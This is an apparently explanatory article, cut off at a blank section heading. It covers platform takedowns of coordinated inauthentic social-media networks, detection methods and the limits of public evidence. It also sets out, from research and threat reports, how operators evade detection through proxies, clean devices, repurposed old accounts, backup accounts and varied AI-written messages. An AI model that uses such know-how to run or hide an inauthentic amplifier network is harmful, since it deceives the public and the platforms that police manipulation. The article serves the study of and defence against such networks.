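# Do platform takedowns stop hyper-active amplifiers, and would they stop amplifiers run by AI?

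## What is a coordinated inauthentic network, and what does a takedown do?

A *coordinated inauthentic network* is a group of social media accounts that work together while misleading others about who runs them or what they are. For example, one person or organisation may run many accounts that pose as unconnected people. Whoever controls the accounts is the *operator*. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, the researcher DiResta lists governments, militaries, political parties and public relations firms among the operators that she and her colleagues studied at Stanford. Platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and X (Twitter until 2023) regularly carry out *takedowns*, in which they remove a set of accounts that they judge to belong to one network. A *suspension* disables a single account, for this reason or any other.

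It is unsettled whether takedowns stop the accounts that do most of the reposting. Some of those accounts disappear when their networks are taken down, some stay up for years, and many belong to real people. The same question now applies to *AI-run networks*, in which language models (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) write the posts of many accounts for one operator and sometimes decide what each account does.

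### A small example

Suppose a consultancy wants a city council to believe that residents oppose a new tram line. It sets up three accounts, the *originators*, which pose as a shopkeeper, a retired engineer and a neighbourhood news page, and writes posts for them. It then sets up forty more accounts, the *amplifiers*, with invented names and faces. These write almost nothing of their own, but repost, like and reply to the originators' posts.

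If every amplifier reposts every post, each post gets forty reposts within minutes, and a passing reader may think it is popular. But the post's *reach*, the number of different people who see or react to it, hardly grows if the amplifiers have no followers except one another.

Suppose one of the forty accounts reposts 600 times a day while the others each repost twenty times. That account is a *hyper-active amplifier*, an account in the extreme upper tail of activity. A resident who really hates the tram and spends her days reposting the shopkeeper and the engineer is also a hyper-active amplifier, but she doesn't know that neither person exists, and she isn't part of the network.

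Real networks often have core accounts and other accounts that amplify them. An operation run from Israel, described in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), used Pages and Instagram accounts that posed as local news outlets and activists. Clusters of automated fake accounts commented on their posts to make these main accounts look busier than they were. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". Twitter (2020) counted 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 amplifiers in a network it attributed to China, or roughly six amplifiers for each core account. Most of the amplifiers had few or no followers.

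### Automation, coordination and deception

In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation, coordination and deception about identity, because each can occur without the others. People who complain about "bots" often conflate the three. Automation means that software performs the account's actions. X permits it as long as the owner labels the account, so a bot that announces when a satellite passes over New York can operate without deceiving anyone. Coordination means that several accounts behave with unusual similarity, as when members of a fan club all repost the same singer by hand. A person with a single invented persona deceives people about identity without coordinating with anyone.

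The tram network needs coordination and deception but not automation, since the consultancy could pay students to tap the repost button. Cinelli and colleagues cite earlier research that found little or no correlation between how coordinated accounts were and how automated they were. They also observe that researchers have become good at detecting coordination but have had only limited success in telling whether it is authentic. Part of the reason is that anyone can see matching reposts and timing (*coordination signals*), while usually only the platform company can see shared devices, phone numbers or payments (*infrastructure signals*).

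Posting at high volume does not by itself make an account automated, coordinated or fake. The resident who reposts all day does so by hand, alone and under her own name.

### What the rules forbid

The *Inauthentic Behavior* policy of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, covers deception by a network of inauthentic accounts, Pages or Groups under the same control. It uses "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for the more sophisticated form, in which "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier version also required that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate, but Meta has dropped that condition and says it applies the policy regardless of what the accounts post.

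Meta also deleted wording that applied directly to amplifiers. The older policy listed deception about the popularity of content, and described fake engagement by connected accounts as a violation in its own right. The current policy does neither. Meta can still remove the forty tram amplifiers under it, but for pretending to be people they are not. The line between acceptable and deceptive behaviour has never been sharp, and Gleicher (2020), then Facebook's head of security policy, acknowledged grey areas in *Inauthentic Behavior Report*.

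X's *Authenticity* (2025) policy covers amplification at much greater length. It combines X's older rules on spam, platform manipulation and misleading identities. Users may not adopt fake personas to deceive, run several accounts to inflate a post's prominence, or trade, buy or sell reposts. They may run up to ten accounts for different purposes, and may coordinate "authentically" in support of a cause. The consultancy breaks this policy with its fake personas, its 43 accounts and its forty simultaneous reposts.

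The resident is harder to classify. Suppose she reposts 400 times a day, by hand and unpaid, from one account in her own name. Meta's definition does not cover her because she uses no false identity. X's policy sets no numerical limit on reposts, and its bans on fake personas, multiple accounts and paid engagement don't apply to her. But X also forbids "engaging with posts aggressively" to drive attention to accounts, websites or initiatives, which might apply because X does not define "aggressively". On an ordinary reading she breaks neither company's rule, but X could decide otherwise. If she joins a group whose members agree to repost one another's posts, she probably does break X's rule, because X bans coordinated exchanges of engagement even between real people.

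Enforcement can also be rougher than the written policy. In February 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, warned that X could suspend accounts not operated by a human tapping on a screen, along with associated accounts. PiunikaWeb later reported a wave of complaints from suspended users, one of whom had 249,000 followers and had been suspended for more than four months. A large following does not by itself protect an account, though complaints like these don't show that the users were innocent.

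### What a platform can do

Suspension is the best-known response, but platforms have several others, and each leaves something standing.

| Measure | Immediate effect | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts | The accounts can no longer post or repost | The operator, its staff and money, and any account that the platform missed |
| Limit visibility | Posts drop out of search, trends or recommendations | The accounts themselves, which can go on posting |
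| Label accounts or posts | Readers see a warning or added context | The accounts, the posts and the reposts |
| Block links | Users see a warning or cannot share the address | The accounts, and the operator's freedom to register a new address |
| Publish the network | Outsiders can study it and other platforms can look for it | Everything, unless the platform also suspends the accounts |

Some of these measures affect amplification without removing any accounts. X reserves the right to switch off reposts and likes on an offending post, which would stop the forty tram amplifiers from reposting or liking it. Blocking links is less effective against an operator who can switch to other web addresses. Meta says the Russian campaign Doppelganger relies on a constantly renewed supply of spoofed websites.

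Suspension can be partial too. If the violation is running multiple accounts, X may ask the user to choose one to keep and then suspend the rest. X forbids suspended users from returning through a new account, a repurposed one or one that somebody else runs for them, but it can enforce this only if it recognises them. Under Meta's policy, when operators have managed or infiltrated a genuine community, Meta may remove the operators and let the uninvolved members stay. A takedown of the tram network that worked as intended would therefore leave the angry resident free to keep reposting.

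### From public archives to bare counts

Facebook began reporting publicly on influence operations in 2017. Twitter went further on 17 October 2018, when it released an archive of more than ten million tweets. Over nine million of them came from 3,800 accounts of the Internet Research Agency, the "troll factory" in St Petersburg, according to *#TrollTracker*, a series by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. By early 2022, Twitter had published 37 datasets on campaigns from 17 countries, with more than 200 million posts, by the company's own count. These archives made independent study possible, but the public data on the Chinese network of 2020 omitted its amplifiers. Twitter published only the 23,750 core accounts, as the Stanford Internet Observatory's analysis, *Sockpuppets Spin COVID Yarns* (2020), notes, so outside researchers never received the larger part of the network.

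In 2022 Twitter began to share data through a consortium of approved researchers. According to Euronews (2023), it had accepted about fifty researchers and was preparing at least a dozen new datasets when Elon Musk bought the company that October. The following February Twitter told academics that it would end their free access to its data. By November 2023 such restrictions had led researchers to cancel, suspend or change more than 100 studies of the platform, according to The Japan Times (2023). Meta still publishes threat reports, though now twice a year instead of quarterly, and Google (2026) lists how many YouTube channels it has terminated in each campaign. Twitter, now X, discloses much less. ASPI's *X’s pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* (2026) reports that X suspended a network of 130 accounts in February 2026 after a news outlet asked about them, but did not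 answer the outlet's questions. In October X announced that it had suspended 13,000 accounts linked to Iran, China and Russia, but gave no breakdown by country, according to *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell from a total alone which accounts were removed and which stayed.

### Amplifiers for hire: the Current Policy takedown

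An amplifier may be only loosely tied to the politics it promotes. In June 2020, for example, Twitter announced that it had removed 1,152 accounts connected with Current Policy, a Russian media website that published pro-Kremlin propaganda. Twitter said the accounts had cross-posted and amplified content in an inauthentic, coordinated way for political ends. Current Policy's own account started in 2013, tweeted almost 58,000 times and gained more than 150,000 followers before Twitter took it down in November 2019. Together the 1,152 accounts had produced 3,434,792 tweets, an average of about 3,000 each, compared with fifteen each for the core accounts of the Chinese network that Twitter disclosed the same month.

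The largest and most popular accounts in the set included humour and photography accounts, and most took little interest in politics. *Cheburashka, Soros, Hillary's Fly* (Bush and DiResta, 2020), a Stanford Internet Observatory report, cautiously links them to twishop.ru, a site where customers could pay for retweets and for tweets containing their links.

An operator that can buy retweets doesn't need to build forty amplifiers. It can rent accounts that already have followers and, unlike empty accounts, have a chance of reaching real people. The seller can serve any customer, so if a platform removes only one customer's originators, the rented amplifiers can still work for the next.

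Twitter removed the twishop accounts in this set despite their popularity. The dataset cannot show how many other accounts the business had, because a takedown archive contains only the accounts the platform removed. It was also unclear which accounts belonged in the dataset. Many that claimed to represent Russian government initiatives turned out to be official, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Dispatches from the June 2020 Twitter Inauthentic Activity Takedown* (2020). Twitter had removed some accounts of a chain of local news sites and left others, and the Stanford researchers could not establish how the chain's owner was connected to Current Policy.

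### Three meanings of "the amplifiers persist"

One way amplifiers can persist after a takedown is that the same accounts stay active. This is *survival*, and anyone with a list of the network's accounts can check for it. DiResta reports that the Stanford group found dozens of accounts still active on X after Meta had identified them, including 81 linked to China. A platform may have overlooked an account that survives this way, or reviewed it and decided to leave it up.

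The claim may instead be that the operator has brought in *replacement accounts*, either newly created or held in reserve. The second part of DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* traces how the Internet Research Agency rebuilt its presence on Twitter after the company suspended its accounts. The operation can then continue even if every original account is gone. Outsiders find replacement harder to establish than survival, because linking a new account to an old operator usually takes infrastructure signals.

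Or other people may have taken over the posting. DiResta points out that the operators of Chinese accounts that posted against American data centres drew on worries about electricity prices and water that many Americans already had. Those worries, and the people who post about them, remain after the accounts are removed.

Researchers can't tell these cases apart by counting reposts alone. A month after the tram takedown, they might find as many reposts against the tram as before. If the reposts come from the original forty accounts, the platform failed to remove those accounts. If they come from forty new accounts that the consultancy controls, the platform removed the original accounts but didn't stop the operator. If they come from residents acting on their own, no network remains.

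## How do platforms decide which accounts belong to a network?

Before a platform can take down the forty tram amplifiers, it has to work out that they belong together. Investigators can examine each account on its own, compare what the accounts do in public, or look for shared devices and connections. Companies usually combine these methods. Meta found the influence networks in its *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis. The report describes automated systems that work at scale and experts who look for new kinds of behaviour.

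### Features of single accounts

A generated face, an odd username or a creation date shared with hundreds of other accounts can raise suspicion. Researchers often reduce an account's features to a *bot score*, an estimate of how far software runs the account. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey that now covers 125 papers, explains that these scores are a poor test of deception because they are prone to error and measure automation rather than deception. Students who tapped the repost button for the tram consultancy would get low bot scores, while the harmless satellite bot would get a high one.

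Profiles have also become easier to fake. Meta describes Russian accounts that used AI-generated photos and videos of the same invented person, backed by AI-generated biographies and research articles. An investigator who looked at only one such profile might find nothing wrong with it.

### Coordination signals

Two accounts perform a *co-action* when they do the same thing to the same item, such as reposting one post or sharing one link. According to the survey, researchers most often study accounts that share the same posts. They also compare hashtags, mentions, images and, on TikTok, audio tracks. Co-actions can link accounts that don't follow or address one another, which helps detection when an operator wants the accounts to look unrelated.

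Researchers have to decide how close in time two actions must be to count as coordinated. In the survey, these windows range from one second to one week. A window of a few seconds mostly catches software or people working from a shared queue, while a week-long window also catches many people who read the same news. Requiring a combination, such as the same link with the same hashtag, reduces accidental matches but misses looser coordination.

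Real people also coordinate, so even a perfect measure of coordination would not show that the accounts were fake. In June 2020 teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets they did not plan to use for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers had not used fake accounts or misled Facebook's users.

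### Infrastructure signals

If all forty tram amplifiers log in from the same two phones in the consultancy's office, the platform has much more direct evidence of common control. It may also find a forty-first account on those phones that has not posted yet. But a shared internet address can mislead too, because a university or mobile operator may put thousands of unrelated people behind one address.

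Companies say little about how they weigh this evidence, partly because operators would read the explanation. Michigan Public (2023) reported that when Meta attributed the Chinese campaign Spamouflage to people linked to Chinese law enforcement, it cited technical signals and behaviour such as posting times and language patterns, but gave no further details. The Record reported that the operators worked in different parts of China but shared proxies, servers that relay a user's traffic and hide its origin. Meta's Ben Nimmo told reporters that the company could not be too specific about its technical indicators.

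Operators try to remove these traces. Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report* describes people in Benin who first used their real accounts to run Pages that posed as French. After Meta took the Pages down, they switched to fake and stolen accounts and used proxies and Tor, a network that hides a user's location, to appear to be in France. An Iranian operation in the 2026 report used proxies and "clean devices" so that its accounts would share little infrastructure. Meta removed both networks despite these precautions, but a company's report cannot include operations it failed to find.

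### A coordination detector, step by step

*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs only public behaviour. It starts with a list of the links, reposts or hashtag sequences that each account shared, and builds a separate network for each kind of behaviour.

Suppose 1,000 accounts are discussing the tram. Three of them are a commuter and two of the consultancy's amplifiers, A and B. Each of these three shares some of the following links once.

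| Link | Accounts that shared it | Weight | A | B | Commuter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper report | 100 | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Shopkeeper's blog post | 10 | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Engineer's cost estimate | 10 | 2 | yes | yes | no |

The weights make rare items count for more, because two people who share an obscure blog post are more likely to be connected than two who share a popular newspaper report. The usual weighting, *TF-IDF*, comes from text search. It divides the total number of accounts by the number that shared the item, takes the logarithm, and multiplies the result by the number of times a given account shared the item. With logarithms to base 10, the logarithm is log(1,000/100) = 1 for the newspaper report and log(1,000/10) = 2 for each of the other two links.

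Each account is now a row of numbers: A is (1, 2, 2), B is (0, 2, 2) and the commuter is (1, 0, 0). The method compares each pair by *cosine similarity*, which runs from 0, for accounts with nothing in common, to 1, for accounts that shared the same things in the same proportions:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²) × √(b₁² + b₂² + b₃²))

- **A and B:** (0 + 4 + 4) / (√9 × √8) = 8 / 8.49 = 0.94
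- **A and the commuter:** (1 + 0 + 0) / (√9 × √1) = 1 / 3 = 0.33
- **B and the commuter:** no links in common, so 0

If every link had the same weight, A's similarity would be 0.82 to B and 0.58 to the commuter, a much narrower gap.

Volume alone does not change the similarity score. If A shared each of its links thirty times as often, every number in its row would grow thirtyfold and its similarity to B would still be 0.94. The angry resident is a harder problem because the formula gives no way to tell her apart from an account that the consultancy controls. She shares the blog post and the cost estimate because she agrees with them, but her row is identical to B's, so their similarity is 1.

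The detector next builds a network in which each account is a point and the similarity between two accounts is the strength of the link between them. It then keeps the most central accounts. Luceri and colleagues measure this by *eigenvector centrality*, which gives an account a high score if it has strong links to other accounts with high scores. The formula is xᵢ = (1/λ) × Σⱼ sᵢⱼxⱼ, where xᵢ is the score of account i, sᵢⱼ is its similarity to account j, and λ is a constant that is the same for every account. Each score depends on the others, but software can solve for all of them at once. In the small example, λ is 1, and the scores are 1 for A, 0.94 for B and 0.33 for the commuter. In the full network, each amplifier has strong links to 39 others, so they all score high, while a commuter with a few weak links scores low.

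Earlier detectors mostly removed weak links between accounts instead of peripheral accounts. Luceri and colleagues compared the two approaches on 49 million tweets from operations in six countries and about 13 million from ordinary users who discussed the same topics. They scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of an operation above a random ordinary user. Guessing gives 0.5. With the thresholds from earlier work, removing weak links gave an AUC of 0.47 to 0.61, depending on the behaviour. Ranking accounts by centrality in a network that merged five behaviours gave 0.84. The operations had ended by 2020, before language models could easily write different posts for every account.

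Comparing every pair of accounts takes a lot of computation. A thousand accounts make about 500,000 pairs, and a million make about 500 billion. Researchers therefore often start with the most active accounts, and Mannocci and colleagues note in their survey that some studies analyse as little as 1 percent of their data. A hyper-active amplifier is then almost certain to be examined, while an amplifier that reposts twice a day may be left out of the analysis.

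### Thirty-four accounts before the 2024 US election

Minici, Cinus and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations*, applied this method to posts on X about the US presidential election. They collected 17.8 million posts by 2.7 million users between May and July 2024. From the links that people shared in May, they built a similarity network of roughly 2,000 accounts and 7,000 connections. They then kept only the 34 accounts whose eigenvector centrality was above the 99th percentile.

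The detector did not use the content of the links, so the researchers could use the accounts' profiles and websites as a separate check. Fifteen of the 34 accounts had the same sentence in their biographies, including the misspelling "clik on the link below". The accounts promoted a set of obscure news sites, four of which were copies of one another. The researchers then found six more accounts in June and July whose sharing closely resembled the original group's.

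This is good evidence that many of the accounts worked together, though it does not identify an operator. The method also detected only link sharing, so it would have missed an amplifier that reposted the group's messages but never shared a link. By 1 July more than 500 accounts had shared the suspicious sites, but the researchers classed only 40 of them as coordinated. The rest may have been ordinary users, undetected members of the network, or a mix of the two.

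### Why thresholds are cautious

A cut-off at the 99th percentile is less extreme than it looks, because fake accounts may be very rare. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 are fake, and a detector catches 99 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of the real accounts.

| | Accounts | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 10,000 | 99% | 9,900 |
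| Real | 99,990,000 | 1% | 999,900 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | | 1,009,800 |

Only about 1 percent of the flagged accounts are fake. Suspending every flagged account would remove nearly all the fake accounts, but also a million real users. The detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,000 real accounts for even half of the flagged accounts to be fake.

Suppose the platform raises the detector's threshold until it wrongly flags one real account in a million, and it now catches only 30 percent of the fakes. It flags 3,000 fake accounts and about 100 real ones, so 97 percent of its suspensions are correct. But 7,000 fake accounts stay up. We should therefore expect some fake accounts to survive a takedown when a platform tries not to suspend real people, even if it doesn't want to spare any of the fakes.

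The same arithmetic makes detectors look better in the laboratory than they would be on a live platform. In the data that Luceri and colleagues used, about 9,700 accounts, almost 6 percent, belonged to operations and 159,000 did not. If the hypothetical detector above were run on that data, 86 percent of the accounts it flagged would belong to operations, compared with 1 percent on the whole platform.

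Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* gives two very different error rates for the same mistaken removals. Meta estimated that about one in ten of its removals was a mistake, but that these mistakes amounted to less than one in 1,000 of all the items people produced. The figures cover pieces of content, not accounts.

Platforms can reduce the trade-off by treating the accounts a detector flags as leads to investigate. Investigators can check a few hundred accounts for shared devices or payments, which they could not do for a million. Platforms can also narrow the search to one topic or one suspicious website, where fake accounts make up a larger share of the total. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) excludes both weak links and peripheral accounts to avoid flagging ordinary users.

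### Similarity that arises by chance

Unconnected people sometimes act alike online because they are awake at the same hours, react to the same news or post a lot. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) try to measure how much of the similarity between accounts arises this way. For each pair of accounts, they randomly reassign the times of the accounts' actions 100 times and count how often the random gaps are as short as the real ones. This gives a p-value, which is roughly the probability that independent accounts would act so close together in time.

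Which accounts appear coordinated depends on what the random version preserves. If it preserves only the period in which each account was active, ordinary daily rhythms look like coordination. Preserving the burst of attention that each post received avoids this error but also hides some real coordination, because forty amplifiers that repost a message within minutes create such a burst themselves.

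Iannucci and colleagues tested their approach on 26 operations that a platform had identified. Their best result was a median F1 of 0.62, for accounts that reposted the same posts. F1 combines the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation with the share of the operation's accounts that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The best of 20 earlier methods had reached 0.39 on the same operations. The 0.62 is somewhat inflated because the researchers gave the method the number of accounts to find.

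They also found that tightly connected groups turn up almost everywhere. In ten cases where detection should be impossible according to their theory, the method always returned a group that was significantly denser than expected by chance, but none of these groups matched the real operation better than a random selection would have. A dense cluster in a similarity network is therefore not enough to show that an analyst has found an operation.

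A small network also has to be far more tightly synchronised than a large one for outsiders to detect it. Iannucci and colleagues give each pair of accounts the score −ln(p) − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts. One standard test can detect a group of k accounts among n only if the average score within the group exceeds √n/(k − 1). For 40 amplifiers among 10,000 accounts, the threshold is about 2.6, which corresponds to a typical p-value of 0.03. For 400 amplifiers, it is 0.25, or a typical p-value of 0.29. The formula rests on simplifying assumptions, including that the scores of different pairs are independent.

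Combining data on several kinds of behaviour should help identify the accounts in a network, and it did for Luceri and colleagues. But Iannucci and colleagues got worse results from combined data than from the best single behaviours, partly because different members of an operation did different things, so merging the data diluted the strongest signal.

### What outside researchers cannot see

People outside the platforms rely almost entirely on coordination signals, and since Twitter ended free access to its data, they often cannot afford even the public posts. Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024), in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, describe the cost of collecting new data on information operations as prohibitive.

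Researchers therefore depend on leads from companies. In late 2023, Meta named 90 X accounts that it had connected to networks on its own platforms. Anyone could have seen that some of the Facebook posts contained "RT" and the names of X accounts, but Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* recounts that outsiders were able to examine the X accounts because of Meta's list.

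### Suspension as ground truth

To test a detector, researchers need *ground truth*, a set of accounts whose real status they know. Lacking anything better, they often use the platform's own decisions, counting accounts it removed as members of an operation and others as genuine. But the platform may have removed genuine accounts or missed members of the operation.

Platforms suspend accounts for spam, harassment and many other reasons, and sometimes by mistake. A published takedown archive is better evidence that an account belonged to a network than a suspension alone, because the company has attributed the accounts in it to a particular operation. But the archive contains each account's whole history, so it may include years of posts that a stolen account's owner wrote before the theft.

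The accounts that stayed up are a bigger problem. Seckin and colleagues assembled 303,000 comparison accounts for the 26 operations by finding users who had posted the same hashtags as the operations on the same days. They warn that some of these accounts may also be coordinated. If an operation used #crypto, the comparison group might include a spammer's network promoting a cryptocurrency. A detector that correctly flagged the spammer's accounts would then be marked as wrong.

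The researchers also collected the two groups differently. Seckin and colleagues had the complete timelines of the removed accounts, sometimes covering many years, but at most 100 posts from each comparison account, all from the matching dates. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that this makes the operations artificially easy to distinguish. They add that accounts that hid better may be missing from the data because the platform never caught them. Detectors that do well on these operations may do worse elsewhere. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, had already found that their classifier performed worse on campaigns and legitimate communities that were not in its training data.

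This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know which amplifiers survive. Of the 34 accounts that Minici and colleagues identified, X had suspended eight and restricted two more by 25 October 2024, according to the main text of their paper, although its appendix lists ten suspended accounts. If only suspended accounts counted as members of the network, most of the 34 would be false alarms, including at least five of the fifteen whose biographies share a misspelt sentence.

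## What is left of a network after a takedown, and how does it rebuild?

X acted against only about ten of the 34 link-sharing accounts that Minici and colleagues found before the 2024 election, but it has been far more thorough with cruder accounts. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) identified 734,173 accounts on X that mostly pasted the same Chinese messages repeatedly. X had suspended 710,595 of them (96.79 percent) by the time the researchers looked them up. This is strong evidence that a platform can remove nearly all of a very large set of coordinated accounts.

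### Near-total removal of crude accounts

The researchers used an archive of posts that X's software had classified as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026. Many accounts in the archive wrote mainly in Chinese. The researchers identified these accounts by their near-absence of kana, the syllabic characters used in Japanese but not in Chinese, and kept the 1,065,150 that had at least thirteen posts with text.

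The researchers then looked for copied messages, ignoring emoji, spaces and links because these often varied between copies. The most frequent message, roughly "an opportunity to make money", appeared 65.6 million times, but only 2,327 of those posts matched exactly before the clean-up. A message counted as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one had posted it more than three times. An account counted as coordinated if such messages made up at least half of its posts. The exact threshold hardly mattered, because copied messages made up either nearly all or almost none of most accounts' posts.

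X had suspended 22.0 percent of a random sample of 57,200 other Chinese-language accounts, less than a quarter of the rate for the accounts that pasted messages. It had suspended at least 84 percent of the coordinated accounts in every topic, and all of those that mainly made political claims. Fewer than four posts in 10,000 were political, though. Most were offers of money, good wishes, small talk or meaningless fragments.

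The 22,394 coordinated accounts that were still active were older than the suspended ones, had posted over a longer period and posted on a less rigid schedule. Part of the difference in lifespan follows from the suspension itself, because an account that X suspends after two days can't have a long posting history. The same may be true of the posting hours, since an account with two days of posts has had little chance to spread them around the clock. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an operator could save an account by varying its schedule.

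### Accounts missing from the 97 percent

An account that pastes one sentence hundreds of times is among the easiest fake accounts to catch. A network that worded each message differently would have fallen into the comparison group, where X had left three in four accounts active. Ichikawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss coordinated AI-written text for this reason.

They also checked the accounts' status only once, so an account that X suspended within an hour and one that ran for a year before X suspended it are counted the same way. The median coordinated account posted for about 1.8 days, compared with ten months for other Chinese-language accounts, measured from the first to the last post in the archive. Its operator may have abandoned it before X acted.

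It is also unclear how well the 97 percent applies to amplifiers. Many of the suspended accounts did amplify others. During a surge in November 2024, only about 22 percent of their actions contained any text, and most of the rest were reposts. But an account that only reposted had no text to compare, so it could not enter the coordinated group. Ichikawa and colleagues define amplifiers separately, as accounts outside the coordinated group that direct at least half of their reposts at it. The number of these reposts must also be significantly higher than chance would produce, given that 1.83 percent of all outside reposts went to coordinated accounts. They give no suspension rate for these amplifiers.

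The amplifiers spread their posts over more of the day than coordinated accounts did. The median coordinated account's posts were about as concentrated as if they had been spread evenly over six or seven hours. The equivalent is between ten and eleven hours for amplifiers and about thirteen for ordinary Chinese-language users. If X looks for rigid schedules, the amplifiers would have been harder to find, but this evidence is weak and nobody has tested the idea directly.

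Even near-total removal did not end the activity. The coordinated accounts posted about 85,000 times on 24 May 2025 and 953,000 times the next day, and the volume kept growing until July. Messages that had not appeared in April made up 78 percent of the posts in the first five weeks of this surge. Many were variants of the same pitch about an "opportunity", with wording that changed from month to month. Ichikawa and colleagues could not establish who was behind the surge, or whether it was one operator or many. Whoever it was could evidently replace accounts and messages faster than X removed them.

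### Ninety accounts that Meta named

X was much slower to remove the 90 accounts that Meta named on 30 November 2023, most of which posed as North Americans. Stanford FSI tracked those accounts.

| Origin, according to Meta | Accounts named | Removed by 16 February 2024 | Removed about twelve days later | Active in late April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 85 | 3 | 81 | 1 |
| Russia | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
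| Iran | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

X removed four accounts in the first eleven weeks. On 16 February The Washington Post reported that the rest were still up, and less than two weeks later X suspended 81 more. The timing suggests that X could have removed them earlier and acted only after the press drew attention to them. The Stanford researchers mention other possible reasons for the delay, such as X disagreeing with Meta's findings or being unable to confirm them.

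While following the 90 accounts, the researchers found 21 others that were not on Meta's list but appeared to belong to the Chinese network. X suspended 99 percent of the Chinese accounts on the list, and at about the same time it suspended 11 of these 21. The other ten stayed active.

One of the ten survived even though anyone who compared it with Meta's list could have noticed the similarities. It claimed to be in Nashville, Arkansas, a town of just over 4,000 people that nine accounts on the list also gave as their home. Its profile photo appeared to come from the LinkedIn page of somebody in Texas. In April 2024 it posted or reposted almost every day, and seven other accounts published a post identical to one of its own.

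The accounts in this network averaged 67 followers. The only Chinese account on the list that X left up was unusual in having 908 followers and a blue checkmark, and it posted about Nepali rather than American politics. One account is too few to show whether its audience, checkmark or subject affected X's decision.

### Returning under another name

Operators can also keep the same brand and promote it through other accounts. The Russian campaign Doppelganger ran a site called Reliable Recent News. After X suspended RRNworld, an account tied to the site, Stanford FSI found another account, RRNmedia, that regularly shared links to the site and appeared to have taken over from RRNworld.

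RRNmedia's profile listed a creation date of September 2011, but its oldest visible posts were from July 2023, so the researchers suspected that somebody had repurposed an old account. Of the seven active X accounts they found for websites on Meta's Doppelganger list, five dated from 2011, more than ten years before anyone had identified the campaign. An operator that buys or steals old accounts can return without registering new ones, and a platform that looks for clusters of recent registrations may miss them.

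Meanwhile, Meta reported that Doppelganger had stopped using brands such as Reliable Recent News on its platforms. The network's operators may have changed their methods only where a company pursued them.

Another Russian brand from Meta's 2023 report, People's Press, lost its X account but continued on TikTok and Telegram, so anyone who checked only X would have counted the removal as a success. Its TikTok account had 13,200 followers by May 2024 and seemed to replace one that no longer existed. In October 2023, the operators told their Telegram subscribers that they were moving to a new channel because several European countries had blocked the old one. The new channel had 5,437 subscribers the following May.

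### Spare accounts in Turkey

In June 2020 Twitter announced that it had removed 7,340 accounts associated with the youth wing of Turkey's ruling party, the AKP. According to Twitter, the network combined fake accounts with stolen ones, including some belonging to organisations critical of the government. In *Information Operations in Turkey* (2023), Merhi, Rajtmajer and Lee investigated whether the operation had continued after the takedown.

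They started with 13 live accounts that had often exchanged retweets and mentions with the removed accounts and posted similar material. They then collected these 13 accounts' followers and the accounts the 13 followed. After excluding President Erdoğan, everyone he followed and all accounts created before 2020, they had 7,973 suspected members of the network. By December 2021, about a year later, Twitter had suspended 2,454 of them, or 31 percent.

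Some users openly prepared for suspension. They described one account as their main account, another as a "retweet account" for reposting, and another as a "backup" in case they lost the main one. Merhi and colleagues found 92 declared retweet accounts and 68 declared backups among the accounts Twitter had removed, and 59 retweet accounts and 112 backups among the live ones. The removed retweet accounts had published an average of about 12,800 tweets each, almost 96 percent of them retweets, compared with about 5,000 tweets for all removed accounts. Twitter did remove some very active amplifiers in this case.

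Other users announced their return in their profiles, with text such as "My old account has been suspended, this is my new account." To find replacements that did not identify themselves, Merhi and colleagues compared usernames. Suppose Twitter had removed an account called notothetram, and a live account was called notothetram2. The names have 23 characters between them and differ by one, so their similarity is 22/23, or 0.96. A live account counted as a replacement if its score was above 0.9. A score above 0.6 was enough if the two accounts also had similar display names or profile texts, or had interacted with at least two of the same users.

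This produced 169 likely replacements, equal to about 2 percent of the removed accounts. The real number could be higher, because a careful operator would choose an unrelated name, or lower, because some of the more than 58 million possible pairs of removed and live accounts will look alike by chance.

The old accounts may have helped to launch the new ones. In January 2020, accounts that Twitter later listed in the takedown retweeted the suspected new accounts 455 times. They also promoted the new accounts in 72 *follow trains*, posts that list accounts for readers to follow. Nearly all the removed accounts still active that month then stopped posting, five months before Twitter announced the takedown. The last tweets of other removed accounts suggest that Twitter had suspended some as early as 2018. Researchers who start measuring on the day of an announcement may therefore miss much of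 the rebuilding.

Merhi and colleagues also argue that less conspicuous accounts kept the network connected. They took a network of 11,551 removed and live accounts that had interacted with one another and deleted the 915 that advertised a role or a group membership. The average distance between two accounts rose only from 3.53 steps to 3.63. But 92 percent of the accounts remained, so it isn't surprising that the distance changed little.

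### Were they real supporters?

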